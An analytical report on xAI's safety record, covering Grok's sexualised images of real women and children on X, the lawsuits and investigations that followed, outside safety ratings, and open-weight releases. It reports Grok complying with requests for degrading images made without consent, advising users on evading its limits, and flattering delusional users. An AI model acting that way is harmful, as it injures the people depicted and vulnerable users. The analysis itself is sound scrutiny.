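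In August, xAI introduced a "spicy" mode for sexual content, TechSpot noted. The mode was part of Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, and let users turn AI-generated images into sexualised video clips. Sexual material made by and for adults is not in itself a safety failure, and many adults want it. But a company that offers it has a harder job than one that refuses all sexual requests, because its system has to distinguish adults from children and real people from fictional ones.

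The published system prompts suggest that xAI did not approach this job very cautiously. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports the state of Virginia's claim, made in a lawsuit, that the prompts told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. This is true as a statement about English, since people often call adult women girls, and a filter that blocked the word would refuse many harmless requests. But if Grok mistakes a child for an adult, it makes a sexual image of a child. xAI treats needless refusals as a serious harm, which was already questionable in biology and looks worse here.

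### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 xAI began letting all users of Grok on X generate and edit images. A user could reply to someone else's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in public. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times, 2026). Many of the images showed real women, and some showed children.

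The most quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted in those 11 days, and classified them with the help of an AI tool. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, of which 101 appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then scaled both numbers up to the full total.

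The sample is large enough that chance adds fairly little error to the 3 million figure. The estimate for children is rougher because it rests on a count of 101, which chance alone makes uncertain by about 20 either way. That gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if every picture was classified correctly. Age is difficult to judge from a picture, so misclassification could add to the error.

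CCDH's estimate depends more on its definition of a sexualized image than on its sampling. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and images of people Grok invented. Some of the 3 million are therefore presumably harmless. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates CCDH's finding, because the number is an estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's category is wider than the usual legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

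CCDH has also been in a legal dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and Musk's side appealed. But Conger and colleagues' analysis and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found the same general pattern using different definitions.

| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share of images |
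|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

Conger and colleagues meant their figure to be conservative, and it still comes to 1.8 million images.

### How xAI restricted the images

xAI, which then owned X, acted in stages. In the first days of January, Grok posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", which Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported as Grok's response to the complaints. A post by the chatbot is weak evidence of what the company had found or was doing. On 8 January X limited image creation on the site to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Critics replied that it also turned the abuse into a paid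 feature.

On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. DW quoted a further measure that blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The rules did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make such images in private.

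Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters tested what Grok would still do by giving it clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, and often told Grok that the person had not consented. In mid-January Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok complied even when one reporter said that a colleague had been abused as a child and asked for a more outrageous pose to embarrass him. In late January it complied with 29 of 43 requests, but the batches are too small for the drop in rate to mean much.

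The same reporters put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. The test was small, and the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex. But it compares Grok directly with its rivals, which a list of incidents can't do, and the result reflects very badly on xAI. xAI replied to Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies".

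xAI also responded much more slowly than in July 2025, when it took the text bot offline within a day. It took about two weeks to block the worst public use of the image feature, and private use continued. This was perhaps partly because there was no faulty update to reverse, since Grok was doing what the editing feature allowed. The feature was also popular. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. xAI therefore had a reason to delay, but this doesn't prove that it delayed for the sake of traffic.

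Removal was also incomplete. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, and even images from deleted posts remained available through their direct web addresses.

### Investigations abroad

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January 2026. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation into X. Vergnolle discusses the investigation as a test of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It was apparently still open when Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect that week.

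Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, said in early February that it was investigating X "as a matter of the highest priority". The country's data protection regulator was looking into privacy violations and the misuse of personal data, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026). Other countries, including India, Australia, France and Brazil, also started inquiries.

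### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. A group of attorneys general wrote to xAI that month, and *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office, lists their demands. One was to let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content. This would have been a modest and sensible feature to build before launch.

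Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes on 23 November 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the deepfakes. Both attorneys general are Democrats. Oregon's Dan Rayfield alleges in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". Virginia's Jay Jones makes much the same charge, and says that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that was behind its rivals. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation.

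The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so their cases depend largely on whether the companies misled people about their safeguards. X had claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and in January it announced that it had fixed the editing of real people's photographs. Virginia says the January statements were false or misleading because people could still make the images in the app and on the website. But as DW quoted the statement, X said only that the fix applied to Grok's account on X. A court could find the statement accurate but still misleading to an ordinary reader.

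Oregon also cites reports of suspected child exploitation made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). xAI and X together sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, after Grok Imagine arrived on X. The increase could reflect more abuse or better detection, and the totals cover all of X as well as Grok. Oregon's stronger evidence is that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI has sent since 2025 were initially usable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

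These are allegations, and both states rely heavily on news reports, so the suits add little new evidence for their length. Proving the claim that Musk and other executives knowingly chose weak safeguards for profit would require internal documents or testimony.

The company argues that the people who tried to make this material broke its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It says it acted promptly when they succeeded, and that it now screens every prompt before making an image and checks every image afterwards. It also says it bans explicit images of real people made without their consent, suspends offenders and reports them to the police.

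Some users did try to get round the safeguards, and Virginia itself says that people openly traded prompts for doing so. But this explains little of what happened in January, when people mostly just tagged Grok and asked. The Reuters reporters did not get round the safeguards either, and several told Grok outright that they meant harm. The defence is stronger if it covers only explicit images, which the reporters did not request, but that leaves out most of what the women pictured complained about.

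The new screening may work better. But the two states allege that Grok can still make sexualised images of people without their consent, and that it advises users on how to get round its limits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). An independent test of the app and website, using photographs of consenting volunteers as in the Reuters experiment, would be a cheap way to check whether the screening has improved.

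## How outside assessors and insiders judge xAI

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card on leading AI companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets independent experts test a model before release, and groups them into six domains. Most of the evidence is public, and companies can add to it by answering a survey. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then grade each company in the domains they know best. They grade against a fixed standard, so every company could in principle get an A. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

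xAI got a D- in the first edition, in 2024, and a D in July 2025. In the third edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it got another D, with a score of 1.17, and came fourth of eight companies. In July 2026 it fell to an F, with 0.65, and to seventh of nine. A D- starts at 0.7, so xAI failed narrowly, and no company did well. Anthropic came first with a C+. At the start of December 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed this edition on its home page as its current index.

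| Domain | Anthropic | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- |
| Current harms | B- | D- | C- | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D- | D- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the two Chinese companies that finished just above xAI, have not published safety frameworks, and xAI scored higher than both on frameworks and risk assessment. It finished below them mainly because of current harms, where the reviewers cited the sexualised images of women and children that Grok generated. The institute had also just added an indicator for major safety incidents to that domain, so some of xAI's fall may come from a change in what the index measures. xAI is weak on preparation for severe risks,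 but not unusually weak for a company outside the top four.

### The reviewers' reasons

The reviewers had three main complaints about xAI's preparation for severe risks: its tests of dangerous capabilities have "gaping holes", nothing links its thresholds to decisions about release, and there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Some of these criticisms are out of date, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before xAI adopted its current framework on 30 June and published much fuller model cards in July and August.

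The reviewers pointed to a lack of data on AI research and development, meaning how well a model can help build better AI. The Grok 4.6 card partly fills this gap with the experiment in which the model sped up xAI's own chat service. But the experiment covers a single engineering task, and xAI doesn't say what level of performance would start to worry it. xAI also created a new gap by dropping several of its earlier tests of Grok as an agent.

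The complaint about thresholds was not quite right even in June, because the framework then in force still set two numerical limits for release. But the reviewers were right about the practice, since xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 in breach of one of those limits. The new framework ties release to a judgment about risk, but with no published thresholds. The reviewers also wrote that xAI has no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. This is a little harsh, because xAI had promised regular internal audits in December 2025, though internal audits are a much weaker check than outside ones.

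The claim about the safety team is the hardest to assess. xAI answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but not for this one, which partly explains the lack of evidence. Someone at xAI evidently built the biology safeguards that LatchBio later ranked first, but CNN reported in January 2026 that xAI's safety team, already small compared with its competitors', had lost several people in the weeks before the sexualised images spread. xAI most likely has a small team that works on refusals and filters and does little visible research on how to keep control of much more capable systems. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, and the reviewers thought that even the top three had no explicit strategy.

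### How much weight the grade deserves

The grades depend heavily on judgment. Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts, not every reviewer grades every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether seven people agreed that xAI deserved an F or whether a few harsh grades pulled down the average. The institute also says it can't verify what companies report and struggles to distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure.

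The index also reflects the institute's politics. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A reader who opposes such a ban, or who thinks companies have no duty to answer a campaigning group's survey, has reason to give the information-sharing grade somewhat less weight.

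Hostility to Musk doesn't explain the result well. He gave the institute $10 million in 2015, when few rich people took AI risk seriously, and in 2023 he signed its letter calling for a pause. The reviewers credit him for backing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They also complain that what he says about AI risk doesn't match what xAI says and does, but they make a similar complaint about the head of Google DeepMind.

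### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a narrower assessment that avoids some of these problems. It scores the published frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks. The team used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, with lower marks for loose wording such as "we may consider" instead of "we will". They also published their reasoning for every score, which makes their judgments much easier to dispute than the index's grades.

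xAI scored 16% overall, level with the chipmaker NVIDIA and just below the median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%. xAI's results for the four parts of the assessment were very uneven:

| Part of the framework | xAI | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 5% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 16% | 20% | 49% |

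xAI was above the median at describing what could go wrong, and only Meta did better at setting out concrete scenarios. It came last of the twelve at committing to do something about them. That is a more useful finding than the overall score, because it locates the weakness in the part of a framework that protects people.

The result is becoming outdated, because the team appears to have scored xAI's framework of August 2025, which xAI has since replaced twice, and SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026. The team also scored commitments rather than conduct, so a company would score badly if it committed to little, even if it did a lot, and could score well while breaking detailed promises. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of the second problem, since it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share test results. xAI had still improved since SaferAI's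 first ratings in October 2024, when it scored zero out of five and came last of six companies, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Those ratings used a different method, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's site, rates companies' whole approach to catastrophic risk and is stricter than SaferAI with some of them, giving Meta 5% where SaferAI gave 21%. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that the site was last updated on 15 September 2025. The site's ratings therefore cover at most xAI's first proper framework and first model cards, and are too old to be cited as a verdict on the company today.

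These assessors agree that xAI's public commitments fall well short of good practice. The index's reviewers and SaferAI both credit xAI with useful work on identifying threats and fault it on governance. But the assessments are not independent. The institute took its framework indicators, along with much of the evidence, from SaferAI and used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. SaferAI also cites AI Lab Watch on Grok 4. The institute's reviewers did their own scoring, so the agreement is still some evidence, but weaker evidence than three separate investigations would provide.

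### Independent tests of Grok

Tests of Grok itself give a more mixed picture. The worst result comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) examines whether six chatbots would recognise and rebut antisemitic, anti-Zionist and extremist claims when ordinary users raised them. Between August and October 2025, the researchers ran more than 25,000 exchanges, in which they asked direct and open questions, held longer conversations, and had the models summarise documents and interpret images. Tom's Guide reported that Grok came last, with 21 points out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude came first, with 80.

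ADL didn't name the version of Grok in its announcement, but the dates show that it ran the test after the "MechaHitler" posts and before the release of Grok 4.1. So Grok did badly even after xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for those posts. Part of the scoring is debatable because people disagree about when opposition to Zionism becomes prejudice, and a model might lose points there for staying neutral. But ADL scored the other five models the same way.

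Grok's results on child safety range from average in one test to terrible in another. *CAREBench* (2026) ran the same prompts three times on each of seven models and counted unacceptable answers. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning failed more than 30% of the time, which is bad but about the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2. The best model, Claude Fable 5, failed 2.3% of the time, and the worst, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, failed 58%.

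Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Its testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 on Grok's app, website and X account between November 2025 and January 2026. The website did not check ages, the app accepted whatever age a user gave, and Grok produced sexually violent language and other harmful material even in Kids Mode. In a statement from the organisation, its head of AI assessments called Grok "among the worst we've seen".

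*CAREBench* tested a model through the interface for software developers, while Common Sense Media tested the products that teenagers use, including their companions, personality modes and public posting. The methods and dates also differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many of Grok's problems with children come from product decisions that xAI could change without training a new model.

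xAI did better on a more recent test. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) measures how often models refuse requests that regulations or company policies prohibit, in four languages. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. Grok 4.3 averaged 0.72, fourth of 14 models, behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 1.00) and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the others scored between 0.5 and 0.65. Another AI model graded the responses, and a high score doesn't show that a model refuses sensibly. Still, the result fits the improvement in refusals that xAI reports in its own model cards.

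A user who shows signs of delusion may never ask for anything prohibited, but a chatbot can still endanger them by agreeing with what they say. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested how chatbots respond to such users, and Grok and Gemini did worst, 404 Media reported. The sycophancy rates that xAI published for Grok 4.1 had already pointed to a tendency to agree with users.

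### Advising from the inside

Dan Hendrycks, who defended xAI over Grok 4, is one of the best-known people in AI safety. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and became xAI's safety adviser when it launched in 2023. He took a salary of one dollar and no shares to limit the conflict of interest.

Hendrycks's influence is easiest to see in xAI's choice of tests. He co-wrote MASK, which xAI used for its honesty limit. He also co-wrote the virology test on which Grok 4 outscored experts, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that xAI uses for biology. I don't think it is a strong objection that xAI grades itself with its adviser's tests, because other researchers use them too, and the index in which xAI received a failing grade draws on the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks.

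The case for advising from inside is that a company in a hurry will probably build its models anyway, and an adviser who knows the risks can at least get it to measure them. The adviser can also propose a threshold at a meeting, which an outside critic can't do. Without Hendrycks, xAI might have published even less.

The argument against advising xAI is that an adviser gives the company credibility without having the power to stop a release. Hendrycks gave it credibility when he vouched for its unpublished tests of Grok 4. The role is also awkward for someone who informs the public about AI. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the launch of Grok 4.5 alongside new models from two of xAI's competitors, OpenAI and Meta.

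xAI's record suggests that this kind of influence is real but limited. The company adopted the tests, then broke the limit based on one of them, and later dropped the limit. Nobody outside can know what Hendrycks argued for in private, or what xAI would have done without him.

### The engineer's lawsuit

An engineer gave a less favorable account in a lawsuit filed in June 2026, alleging dismissal for raising safety concerns, and testified in New York in October. The allegation is unproven. The engineer would need to show that the concerns were really about safety and that they were the reason for the dismissal. Employers and dismissed staff often disagree about why a dismissal happened, and internal messages are usually better evidence than either side's testimony.

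The suit is still relevant to how far outsiders can trust xAI's own reports. Many of xAI's tests are private, so its staff are among the few people who could say whether a published figure is wrong or whether the company ignored a bad result. The framework xAI adopted at the end of that month no longer promises to protect staff who report breaches, though the timing may be a coincidence. xAI has also published no whistleblowing policy. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one. The reviewers considered whistleblowing policies, among other things, when they gave xAI an F for governance.

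### Releasing the weights

xAI has been more open than most of its American rivals in one respect. It has released some models with open weights, which means that anyone can download a model's trained parameters, run it and alter it. xAI released Grok-1 this way in March 2024, and in August 2025 it did the same with Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. Musk said then that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. He had earlier described a general policy of opening each version once its successor was fully out.

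There is a good case for releasing model weights openly. Researchers can run their own tests on an open model without asking permission, which matters because xAI's private tests have been hard to check. Nobody can quietly change the instructions of a model that runs on someone else's computer, the way Grok's instructions were changed in May 2025. Open weights also make it harder for a few companies to control the technology.

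xAI can't enforce its safeguards once people can download a model and run it themselves. Its biology and chemistry filters run on its own servers, so they don't apply when the model runs elsewhere. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps a little more, but users can retrain it to comply. xAI also couldn't stop misuse of a downloaded model by suspending accounts, or recall the model if it later discovered a danger.

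For the models xAI has released so far, this probably did little harm. Grok-1 was a raw model that xAI had not trained to hold a conversation, and Grok 2.5 was a year old and well behind the best models. Releasing Grok 4 would be riskier, because xAI relies on filters to contain the model's knowledge of biology. If Musk's policy still holds, xAI will eventually release Grok 4 too.

xAI already measures what its models know about weapons with the safeguards switched off, which is roughly the condition in which a determined user would run an open model. It could publish a limit on those results above which it will keep the weights private. A promise to open each model on a schedule makes sense only if the company is prepared to break it when a model is too dangerous.
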